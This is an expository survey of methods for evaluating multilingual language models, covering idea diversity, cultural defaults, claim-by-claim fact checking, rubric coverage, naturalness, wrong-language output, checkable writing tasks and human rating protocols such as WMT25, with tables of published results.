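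Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer result by labelling the metaphors instead of embedding them. They had a language model label what each of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer images. In the original data, the river's share was 90.2%. The two clusters were largely an artefact of the embedding plot, but the concentration on one idea was real. People also compare time to a river, and neither team measured how often.

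Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the prompts, for instance by asking for startling imagery. Embedding diversity rose a great deal, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Wording alone can apparently increase embedding diversity, so a developer who optimised for it might get more varied prose with the same few ideas.

There is some evidence that newer models produce more diverse ideas. On Terwiesch and colleagues' product task, the diversity score was 0.585 for the original GPT-4, 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.773 for the students. Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave 0.763, close to the students' score and better than the results on model similarity would suggest. However, o3-mini, released in 2025, filled its lists with desk organisers and scored 0.495. This task was also in English, and the customers were American.

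### Sameness in thirteen languages

The broadest multilingual evidence comes from Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 30 native prompts in each of 13 languages, including Basque, Japanese, Polish and Vietnamese, from a public collection in which about three people had answered each prompt. They had 23 open-weight models answer every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.657 between answers from different people.

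That comparison sets one model against several people, which is fair if the concern is that millions of users consult the same model. The like-for-like comparison, between different models and different people, showed a smaller gap, 0.750 against 0.657. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and the reverse was true in Basque.

The same-model gap was positive in all 13 languages with two other embedding models. It was also positive with a measure that uses no embeddings, the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap.

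Models that translated better into a language also gave more uniform answers in it, relative to people. Davey and colleagues did not manipulate anything, so this is only an association, but it suggests that improving a model's Basque or Vietnamese won't by itself make its ideas more varied. The prompts are general open-ended requests, only some of which ask for brainstorming. The study includes no closed models and leaves out Arabic, Turkish, Indonesian and all South Asian languages. Basque is its only low-resource language, so the results may not hold for Yoruba or Burmese.

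Using several languages may also make a model's answers more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models reason in 15 languages and found more varied output when the reasoning language was farther from English in the model's internal representation. One of its methods pools English answers that the model reached by reasoning in different languages, so it is more useful to English speakers than to speakers of other languages.

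### The pull towards Western defaults

A brainstormed list can be varied but suited to the wrong culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They also tested seven models on choices such as which of two names is more likely locally. Models usually scored over 10 points higher when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and didn't. The largest gap was 68 points, for an Aya model in Bengali.

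This comparison changes both the language and the mention of the country, so part of the gap may reflect weaker proficiency in Bengali. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separated proficiency from local knowledge by also testing models on questions that don't depend on culture. It found that local languages generally give better access to local knowledge, but that weaker proficiency often hides this advantage.

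Naming the country in a prompt can make a model's answers less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the country. When the country was named, the stories were more alike (for Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368) and an LLM judge found them more stereotyped. The rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the noise. A tester who adds "in Malaysia" to every prompt may therefore get answers that fit the country better but vary less, so it is worth running both versions.

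To measure which countries models default to, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, compared the internal activity of three small models with profiles of 22 countries while the models answered creative prompts that named no country. About 60% of answers were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom, against 9% if every country were equally likely. The study varied the country but not the language of the prompt, so this figure doesn't show how models answer requests in Malay. Strengthening the features linked to a country produced rarer and more faithful references than naming the country did, which suggests that the models contain more information about these places than usually appears in their answers.

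Other models may lack the knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option on 87.0% of multiple-choice questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of open answers. Many of the faulty answers used Western explanations instead. Better prompting would help a model that has the knowledge, but a model without it would need more training data.

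A model's default answers lean toward American culture on some topics but not others. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors written without a named culture with those written for the United States and for other cultures. For time, death and freedom, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to some of the others, but for some concepts the difference vanished or reversed. A tester therefore has to check whether answers fit the local culture for each topic.

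### Where the measures break across languages

Embedding measures give nonsense high diversity scores because nonsensical answers have little in common. Gemma 3 270M appeared unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when Davey and colleagues read its output, they found incoherent strings of characters. This failure is most likely in the languages that models write worst, so evaluations should remove answers that a reader can't follow before measuring diversity.

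The scale of the similarity scores also depends on the embedding model. In the 13-language study, the same human answers had a similarity of 0.657 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.727 with BGE-M3's. The embedding models largely agreed on which languages had the largest gaps, but their ranking correlated only weakly with the character measure's (0.38, which could be chance). Comparing two models in Russian is therefore much safer than claiming that models are more repetitive in Russian than in Polish.

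Embeddings probably work worst in low-resource languages. A model trained on little Yoruba may capture only the language and topic, and so give two different Yoruba ideas similar embeddings. Basque is the only low-resource language in the study, so this is more a reasonable expectation than a measured result. NoveltyBench's classifier has a similar problem, because it was trained on English pairs and people would have to label new pairs for each language.

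Rarity depends on whom one asks. A simple score is

rarity = 1 − (people in the reference group who gave the idea / people in the group)

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked people and six models which language a Spanish speaker should learn next. English was suggested by 56% of the people but none of the models, which preferred Portuguese or French. English therefore has a rarity of 0.44 among the people and 1.0 among the models, so a test that used model answers as its reference would score people's most common suggestion as the most original. Similarly, a dawn walk to gather fallen durians would be rare in an American sample but ordinary in a Malaysian one. Using a language model to score originality doesn't avoid this problem, and *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) notes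 that evidence on how well such scoring works in several languages is still limited.

A local reference group is hard to assemble. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but abandoned the pilot because they suspected language models had written most of the responses. Terwiesch and colleagues avoided this problem by using ideas from 2021. For Malay, the safest method may be to have twenty people write their answers by hand, in person.

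A speaker of the language can score a model's brainstorming answers in a little over six hours, assuming 23 prompts, five answers per prompt, ten ideas per answer and 20 seconds per idea. The scorer sorts the 1,150 ideas into groups and marks each for fit and feasibility. The same pass shows how often a list repeats itself and how often five users would get the same list.

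## Scoring long-form answers

Suppose a Malaysian student asks a model, in Malay, for 400 words on why shadow puppetry (*wayang kulit*) has become rare in the state of Kelantan. A reader could check whether the response answers the question at the requested length (instruction following), whether its statements are true (factual support), whether it includes the important reasons (coverage), whether each paragraph leads to the next (coherence), and whether it reads as if a Malay speaker wrote it (naturalness). The reader would also notice if the response were in Indonesian instead of Malay.

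Evaluators often merge some of these criteria. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people rate 8,617 texts in six languages for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They defined informativeness to include relevance, completeness and correctness. An accurate answer that omits the main reason and a complete answer with one serious error could therefore both get 3 out of 5, although the models' developers would need to fix different problems.

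### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual way to score factual support is FActScore, which researchers introduced in 2023 for English biographies. A language model first splits the answer into claims, each a short statement that makes sense by itself. A search program then finds the passages in a reference source, usually Wikipedia, that best match each claim. A language model reads these passages and labels the claim as supported or not supported. The score for the answer is

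factual precision = supported claims / all claims

and the tester averages it over many answers.

The score depends on the reference source as well as the answer. Suppose the answer about shadow puppetry contains 40 claims. A small Malay encyclopedia supports 30 of them, so the score is 75%. A fuller source supports 36, so the same answer scores 90%. If t is the share of claims that are true and c is the share of true claims that the source contains, a perfect checker would give a score of t × c. A low score can therefore mean that the model made false claims or that the source is incomplete.

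Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, measured how large this effect can be. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 32 people in each of three languages, and native speakers checked the claims, first against one Wikipedia page in the language and then against the whole internet. They also ran an automatic checker based on Gemini Pro. These are the percentages of GPT-4's claims that each method counted as supported:

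| Checker and source | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, one Wikipedia page | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 |
| Native speaker, one Wikipedia page | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| Automatic, Google search | 90.3 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Native speaker, whole internet | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 |

GPT-4 looks far less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish when its claims are checked against one Wikipedia page, but about equally accurate in both when they are checked against the internet. Dividing the second row by the fourth gives a rough estimate of c, the share of supportable claims that the page contained. It is about 91% in Spanish and 63% in Bengali. The internet contains errors, so some of the claims it supports may be false.

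A thin source can also hide differences between models in the same language. GPT-4's biographies scored only three points higher than Gemini Pro's when checked against one Bengali page (61.2 to 57.8), but almost 16 points higher when checked against the internet (97.5 to 82.0). GPT-4 evidently included more true statements that the page lacked, and each of these lowers its score when the page is the only source.

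The automatic steps add their own errors, which tend to be more frequent in languages with fewer resources. When GPT-3.5 split answers into claims, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali, while GPT-4 made 0.08 and 0.14. When GPT-4 checked claims, it often labelled them as supported when the passages did not contain them, apparently because it had learned the facts in training. Many of these claims were true, so its scores overstated how well the passages supported the answers but were sometimes closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

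Many checkers use only two labels, so an unsupported claim looks the same as a false one. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) labelled claims as supported, contradicted or undecided. They had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1% and left 30.5% undecided. The articles are therefore 68% accurate if undecided claims count as wrong and 98% accurate if they are excluded. The true figure lies in between, because the undecided claims are a mixture of obscure facts and plausible inventions.

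A checker can also fail when its evidence is misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave models 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, first with sound evidence and then with damaged versions. Misleading edits cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%, and the losses were larger in languages with fewer resources. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap between languages.

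### Factual accuracy across languages

Most studies report that models make up more content in languages they handle less well. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained classifiers to find *hallucinations*, which here means content that a supplied text does not support. They tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found the highest rates in Icelandic. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination. However, the classifiers were trained on artificial errors and may be less accurate in Icelandic.

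Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, tested longer answers by asking three models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. The models also answered in Chinese about the 1,838 subjects that have a Chinese Wikipedia page. The team checked each answer against the subject's Wikipedia page in the same language, and again with pages from a Wikipedia search added. These are the percentages of GPT-5's claims that the checker counted as supported:

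| Subject | English, one page | English, with search | Chinese, one page | Chinese, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 55 | 56 | 38 | 20 |
| Disasters | 66 | 63 | 40 | 18 |
| Cars | 67 | 61 | 42 | 30 |

The Chinese scores are 17 to 26 points lower, although the subjects with a Chinese page tend to be better known and so should be easier. But the measurement is flawed, because adding search results to the evidence halved GPT-5's scores on Chinese rivers and disasters, and extra pages can't make a true claim false. The checker reads only the five highest-ranked paragraphs for each claim, so less useful search results probably ranked too high and pushed out the useful paragraphs.

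The checkers were also small and differed by language, with Llama 3.1 8B for English and Qwen2.5 7B for Chinese. To test the Chinese checker, the team translated English claims and their evidence into Chinese and compared the checker's labels with human labels for the originals. The checker marked 53.9% of the claims as supported, while people marked 61.7%. This 7.8-point difference is less than half of the gap between the languages. The rest could come from GPT-5 or from Chinese Wikipedia's thinner coverage, which this test didn't measure because it used translated English pages.

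The comparison is more reliable within English, where GPT-5 scored 74% on the most-viewed rivers and 50% on the least-viewed. An average over famous subjects therefore overstates a model's reliability on small rivers and villages, the subjects on which speakers of small languages are most likely to want local detail.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no link between hallucination and a language's resources. The study avoided the problem of missing articles by using fairly long Wikipedia articles in each of 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote questions answerable from each article, and eleven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them in the same language. A detector compared each answer with its article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

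The detector makes mistakes, so the team corrected for them. If it marks D of the N tokens, and tests have shown its precision to be P (the share of marked tokens that are truly hallucinated) and its recall R (the share of hallucinated tokens that it marks), the estimate is

hallucination rate = (P × D) / (R × N)

Suppose the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of the marked tokens are hallucinated, and these are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens. The true total is therefore about 800, which is a hallucination rate of about 8%.

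The models' average hallucination rates over the 30 languages were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%). This doesn't prove that the models know as much in Sindhi as in Hebrew, because each language had its own questions and the Sindhi ones may have been easier. Native speakers checked the detector in only five languages, all high-resource. For the others, the team estimated its precision and recall from errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose.

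The choice of reference matters even when the biographies in every language are about the same people. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi) had models write biographies in 19 languages and found differences in hallucination, especially between high- and low-resource languages. An earlier version, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), used English Wikipedia as the reference. This gives every language an equally detailed source, but a fact that appears only in the Swahili article would count as unsupported. Combining sources is probably better. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that pooling the Wikipedias of several languages narrowed the gap between English and the others as references.

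### What the answer leaves out

A model can get perfect factual precision by writing three safe sentences. When Vu and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 100 people in each language, its biographies averaged 81 claims in Spanish but 46 in Bengali. GPT-4 scored equally in both languages when its claims were checked against the internet, even though the Bengali biographies contained little more than half as many claims. Refusals can also distort the score, because it covers only the biographies that the model wrote. GPT-4 declined to write 27% of the Spanish biographies and 3% of the Bengali ones.

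The missing quantity is *coverage*:

coverage = expected points that the answer includes / all expected points

In *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska et al., 2024), native speakers of five languages rated long answers, and omissions and factual errors strongly predicted their ratings. Measuring omissions requires a list of the points an answer should include. For a translation, the original text can supply this list. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026), for example, splits a biography and its translation into claims and counts how many match in each direction. An open-ended answer has no original text, so evaluators turn to experts for the list.

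*IndQA*, which OpenAI released in November 2025, is a large example. As OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) explains, 261 experts wrote 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life in 12 languages, including Telugu, Odia and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric that lists what an answer should include or avoid, with points for each criterion. A model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

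score = points for the criteria met / all possible points

An invented rubric for the question about Kelantan could look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the state government restricted performances from the 1990s on religious grounds | 5 | no |
| Explains that few apprentices now train with master puppeteers | 3 | yes |
| Mentions competition from television and film | 2 | yes |
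| Does not confuse Kelantan's tradition with Java's | 2 | yes |

The answer earns 7 of 12 points, or 58%. Without weights it would score 75%, and a claim checker might give it 100% because all its claims are true. Of the three methods, only the weighted rubric counts the missing main reason heavily.

OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA but still have substantial room to improve. According to Parameter, a news website, GPT-5 scored below 40%. Today's leading models are stronger. OpenAI tested the questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, in some cases, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed, so GPT-5's score does not estimate how often it satisfies Indian users.

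OpenAI warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. It may also exaggerate progress. A model that can answer a question half the time will sometimes fail by bad luck when the experts test it, and the question stays in the set. A later model with the same ability would appear to have improved. OpenAI also warns against comparing languages, because the questions differ from one language to another.

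The rubric method has two further weaknesses. First, the grader can be wrong, and good questions don't guarantee that it grades reliably in Odia or Punjabi. Second, a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw. If the answer about Kelantan met all four criteria but also invented a famous puppeteer, it would still score 100%. Claim checking would probably catch the invention, so the two methods work best together.

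### Naturalness

Neither method measures how naturally an answer reads. People can rate naturalness, as they did at WMT25. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) instead tried to measure it automatically. They took 3,722 subjects that are popular on the English, Chinese and French Wikipedias and had models describe each one in all three languages. They then compared the models' texts collectively with the Wikipedia texts, which they assumed show how native speakers write.

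Their first measure compares vocabulary. Let P(w) be the frequency of word w in the human texts and Q(w) its frequency in the model's, and let M be the average of the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of texts use every word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. For example, Malay has two words for "we", *kita*, which includes the listener, and *kami*, which doesn't. Suppose native writers use them equally often, but a model, influenced by English, uses *kita* 90% of the time. Counting only these two words, the divergence is about 0.15.

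The second measure compares grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows which word depends on which, with each word labelled as a noun, verb and so on. The program breaks the trees into small fragments and counts how many fragments two sentences share. It then averages these similarities and computes

divergence = similarity among human sentences + similarity among model sentences − 2 × similarity between the two groups

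If the two groups use the same structures equally often, the result is 0.

The table gives some of the results as percentages, where lower numbers mean more natural text. The human row compares samples of human writing, which also differ somewhat from one another.

| Writer | English vocabulary | French vocabulary | Chinese vocabulary | Chinese grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 2.9 |
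| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 20.7 |

All three models' vocabulary is closest to that of human writing in English and furthest from it in Chinese. Guo and colleagues also found direct signs of English influence. Chinese often lists adjectives without a word for "and". In equal amounts of text, two adjectives joined by a conjunction appeared 4 times in native Chinese, 22 times in Llama's Chinese and 37 times in native English. One of Llama's Chinese essays ended with a literal version of "the winner was announced", which is grammatical but few Chinese writers would use.

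A model that does better on knowledge tests can write less naturally. Qwen2 correctly answered 80% of the questions in CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and Llama 3.1 answered 55%, but Llama's Chinese was closer to human writing on both measures. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen2 was trained on more synthetic text, but its developers haven't published enough about the data to confirm this.

These measures work only on large collections of text, so they can't show that a particular answer is unnatural. Guo and colleagues tried to validate them with human raters but gave up because the raters found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts. The measures also penalise any departure from an encyclopedia's style, even a friendly tone that a user would like. The scores depend partly on sampling settings, too. When the team made the models sample words more randomly, every model's Chinese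 vocabulary moved closer to the human one, although its knowledge of Chinese had not changed.

Most low-resource languages lack the reference texts and parsers that the method needs. Guo and colleagues argue that naturalness should not be the priority in these languages until models perform reasonably well in them. That was sensible in 2024, but models have improved since and probably now perform reasonably well in many more languages.

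### The wrong language, dialect or script

Even a fluent, accurate answer is of little use in a language that the user can't read. For CaLMQA, Arora and colleagues asked seven models questions in 23 languages, without saying which language to answer in, and checked the answers with language-identification software. Llama 3 70B answered in the wrong language 79% of the time, mostly in English or Spanish, while GPT-4o did so less than 5% of the time. For questions in Afar, a language of the Horn of Africa, most models used the right language in only 24% to 32% of their answers. Current models would probably do much better, at least in widely spoken languages.

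The check for wrong-language answers fails in some of the languages where testers need it most. None of the software could reliably recognise Balochi, Hiligaynon, Kirundi or Papiamento, so the team left them out. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong-language answers, 0.8%, but it returned an error message for many questions in low-resource languages. Testers have to count missing answers as failures, or a model can improve its score by not answering.

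Dialects are harder to check because language-identification software often gives several of them the same label. "I want to know how" is *ʿāyiz aʿraf izzāy* in everyday Egyptian Arabic and *urīdu an aʿrifa kayfa* in Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. If a user asks for a joke or a text message in Egyptian and the model replies in Standard Arabic, a tool with a single label for Arabic marks the language as correct. Checking the reply's factual claims would not catch the error either. However, Egyptians normally write official letters in Standard Arabic, so the tester has to decide for each prompt which variety is appropriate.

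Malay and Indonesian pose the same difficulty, though they have separate names. They share most of their vocabulary, but *kereta* means a car in Malay and usually a train in Indonesian, so an answer that mixes the two can mislead readers as well as irritate them. A single label for the whole answer would miss one Indonesian sentence in a Malay text, so testers should check each sentence, though short sentences are harder to classify. Script is easier to check, because a program can tell from the characters whether a Serbian answer is in Cyrillic or Latin letters.

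### Writing tasks with a checkable outcome

Another approach is to set a writing task whose success a program can check. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, have two copies of the same model talk to each other, with each copy holding information that the other lacks. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Easy Twenty Questions.** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 words and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the test language to find it.
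- **MCQ Conversation.** One copy has a passage, and the other has a multiple-choice question about it. The second copy may ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before it chooses from four options.
- **Code Reconstruction.** One copy explains a short Python program in the test language. The other rewrites the program from the explanation, and the result has to pass the original's tests.

In the first two tasks, the answering copy outputs only "yes", "no" or "maybe", in English. Software checks that the questions and explanations are in the test language, and a conversation in the wrong language counts as a failure. The tasks need no reference answers, human raters or LLM judges.

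Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages, ten at each resource level. The table shows success rates for four of the models, first in high-resource languages and then in low-resource ones.

| Model | Twenty Questions | MCQ Conversation | Code Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6 / 44.8 | 77.3 / 58.8 | 89.0 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1 / 44.1 | 73.3 / 57.1 | 89.2 / 81.7 |
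| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.9 / 11.0 | 76.6 / 36.6 | 87.6 / 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 / 5.0 | 33.5 / 23.1 | 46.1 / 13.6 |

In high-resource languages, Qwen2.5 72B nearly matches GPT-4o on two of the tasks, but it falls far behind in low-resource languages such as Amharic and Yoruba. Llama scores 23.1% on MCQ Conversation in those languages, about the same as guessing.

MUG-Eval's scores correlate at more than 0.75 with three existing benchmarks, which Song and colleagues take as validation. But the comparison mixes weak and strong models, which inflates such correlations. Two of the three benchmarks are also multiple choice, so agreement with them is not evidence that MUG-Eval measures writing.

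The method measures whether a model can make itself understood, but only by another copy of itself. Two copies may share the same mistaken Yoruba word and succeed even though a Yoruba speaker wouldn't understand it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bare, functional question scores as well as an elegant one and that they haven't done a comprehensive human evaluation. Scores also depend on reading comprehension. When they examined 160 of GPT-4o's English and Korean conversations, most failures in MCQ Conversation came from the copy that had misread the passage, not from the one that wrote the questions.

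Verifiable instructions are a simpler kind of checkable task. The English benchmark IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as length, a required keyword or a format. A program could check that the answer about Kelantan has 350 to 450 words and mentions *dalang*, the Malay word for a puppet master.

Several teams have extended this idea to other languages. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) translates and localises the 541 items into 30 languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) has about 800 human-verified examples in each of 14 Indic languages, some translated from IFEval and some with constraints written to suit the languages. But according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), most benchmarks of this kind are still centred on English.

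Some of these constraints don't work in every language. Hindi has no capital letters, so an instruction to use only capitals doesn't apply, and a word limit is hard to check in Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words. *M-IFEval* (2025) therefore includes rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-4o scored highest on the English benchmark, but o1 and Claude Sonnet scored higher on M-IFEval, so a developer who relied on the English results would have picked a weaker model for instructions in these three languages.

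Programs can check only what developers can express as a rule. *XIFBench* (2025) tries to cover a wider range of constraints than format alone, but nobody can write a string-matching rule for an instruction like "explain this to a ten-year-old".

### Coherence

Coherence has the weakest automatic measures of all the criteria. Shuffling the paragraphs of the answer about shadow puppetry hardly changes its factual precision, because the claims are the same. The rubric score stays at 58%, the vocabulary and sentence structures are identical, and the answer is still in Malay and still passes the word count and keyword checks. Only a reader would notice that the conclusion now comes before the question it answers.

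Programs can detect the worst failures. Arora and colleagues flagged any answer that repeated a sequence of at least 20 tokens four or more times. This rule flagged 52% of the answers from the 13-billion-parameter Aya model and under 3% of GPT-4o's. It would miss an answer that makes the same point four times in different words, which is the more likely fault in a current model.

Evaluators therefore have to rely on human or LLM judges, and human judges don't always agree. Two people rated each text in Alam and colleagues' data. On an index where 1 means identical ratings, their agreement on summaries was 0.81 or 0.82 for informativeness, plausibility and faithfulness but only 0.68 for clarity, which includes structure and fluency.

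## Human raters in many languages

Native speakers can judge aspects of coherence and tone that programs miss, so evaluators check every automatic method against their judgments. But people make mistakes and disagree, and their time costs money. These problems grow when an evaluation covers many languages.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

In a *rating protocol*, a person reads one answer and scores it on a fixed scale, often once for each criterion. In a *pairwise protocol*, the person reads two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. WMT25 used ratings, while Aya annotators and Chatbot Arena voters compared pairs of answers.

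When there are many models, rating each answer takes less time than comparing answers in pairs. Rating 16 models on 46 prompts in one language means reading 736 answers. At two and a half minutes each, enough to read 300 words and give three scores, this takes about 31 hours. Comparing every model with every other would mean judging 120 pairs per prompt, or 5,520 pairs in total, and reading 11,040 answers. Comparing 15 of the models with a single reference model would cut this to 690 pairs, but raters wouldn't compare those 15 directly with each other.

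Ratings can miss small differences in quality. Two explanations of why shadow puppetry is dying out may both get a 6, although anyone who read them side by side would prefer one. Pairwise comparisons capture that preference but don't measure how good either response is. If two models both write Yoruba that a reader can barely follow, one will still win, and the win rate will look the same as if both had written well.

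Neither protocol records the rater's reasons unless the evaluators ask for them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a dataset for testing LLM judges, collects a written rationale with each human preference. Its researchers translated 20 of its 125 English instructions by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. Rationales take time to write, which may be one reason the multilingual part is small.

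### The WMT25 ratings

The WMT25 task received no valid entries, so Kocmi and colleagues ran popular models themselves. People then rated the answers of 16 models to the same 46 questions in each of ten languages. That is 7,360 answers, each scored from 1 to 7 on three criteria. The rubric describes only the odd scores:

| Score | Instruction following | Naturalness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
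| 7 | follows every instruction | could be by a native speaker | logical, with a clear order |
| 5 | covers the main points but misses details | noticeable faults that hardly hinder reading | a few gaps or abrupt changes of topic |
| 3 | follows only a small part | several grammatical errors, hard to follow | no overall flow |
| 1 | ignores the request, or is in the wrong language | incomprehensible, or in the wrong language | no structure |

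These are the average scores over the ten languages:

| Model | Naturalness | Coherence | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 5.94 | 6.20 | 6.24 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.22 | 6.25 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.65 | 6.09 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Claude 4 | 5.74 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 5.96 |
| Mistral Medium | 5.68 | 6.03 | 6.16 | 5.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.59 | 6.07 | 6.15 | 5.94 |
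| Command A | 5.65 | 6.03 | 6.12 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.57 | 5.99 | 6.13 | 5.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.73 | 5.93 | 6.02 | 5.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.57 | 5.95 | 6.10 | 5.87 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.33 | 5.88 | 5.89 | 5.70 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 5.10 | 5.75 | 5.73 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.82 | 5.26 | 5.56 | 5.21 |
| Command R7B | 4.77 | 5.38 | 5.47 | 5.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.75 | 5.35 | 5.40 | 5.17 |
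| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 4.27 |

GPT 4.1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.04 points, well within the margin of error. The lead comes entirely from naturalness, as Gemini scores 0.01 and 0.02 points higher on the other two criteria. The ten best models are within 0.26 points of one another.

Every model scored lowest on naturalness, which is also where the models differed most. The gap between the best and worst model is 2.06 points for naturalness, 1.79 for coherence and 1.76 for instruction following. Mistral 7B is far behind the rest, but the pattern holds without it (1.19, 0.96 and 0.85). Kocmi and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to write text that sounds native enough to use directly. The scale could also explain part of the difference in gaps between criteria, because scores for instruction following are so close to 7 that strong models have little room to differ.

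The leading models average about 6, a score the rubric doesn't describe, so two raters can reasonably mean different things by it. A clear, well-organised English answer to a Hindi prompt should get 1 for instruction following and 1 for naturalness, but it could get 7 for coherence and so average 3. The rubric also has no criterion for factual accuracy, so an answer that invents a famous puppeteer in good Hindi could score 7 on all three criteria.

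### The 2026 edition

The 2026 edition compared teams' entries, all under 10 billion parameters, instead of well-known models. WMT planned to combine automatic and human evaluation, with people rating each team's primary system first if there were too many entries for the budget. But the official open-ended score is the pass rate on constraint checks, so it can't be compared with the 2025 ratings.

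The organisers, Schmidtová, Artemova and colleagues, subtitled their findings paper "Small models are not yet polyglots". The official scores that Sant and colleagues report for their own entry fit that description:

| Language | Score | Rank among seven teams |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 86.6 | 2 |
| Spanish | 86.0 | 2 |
| Italian | 83.4 | 3 |
| German | 80.3 | 4 |
| Russian | 78.3 | 4 |
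| Turkish | 65.9 | 5 |
| Czech | 61.5 | 6 |
| Slovak | 55.1 | 5 |
| Finnish | 47.8 | 6 |

The entry averaged 73.6 in these ten languages, for which the team had tuned it, and 62.4 in all 24. If 62.4 is a plain average over languages, the entry averaged about 54 in the other 14. But small models can do better in Finnish, where five teams under the same size limit beat the entry's 47.8.

In the 2025 human ratings, all five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored below all eleven larger ones on every criterion. The best of the five, Aya Expanse 8B, was 0.84 points behind GPT 4.1 on naturalness but only about half a point behind on the other two criteria.

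### Measuring agreement

If two competent people often disagree about the same answers, a single person's judgment says little about any one answer. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when two raters sort the same cases into categories:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each rater chose at random but kept the same overall mix of choices. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

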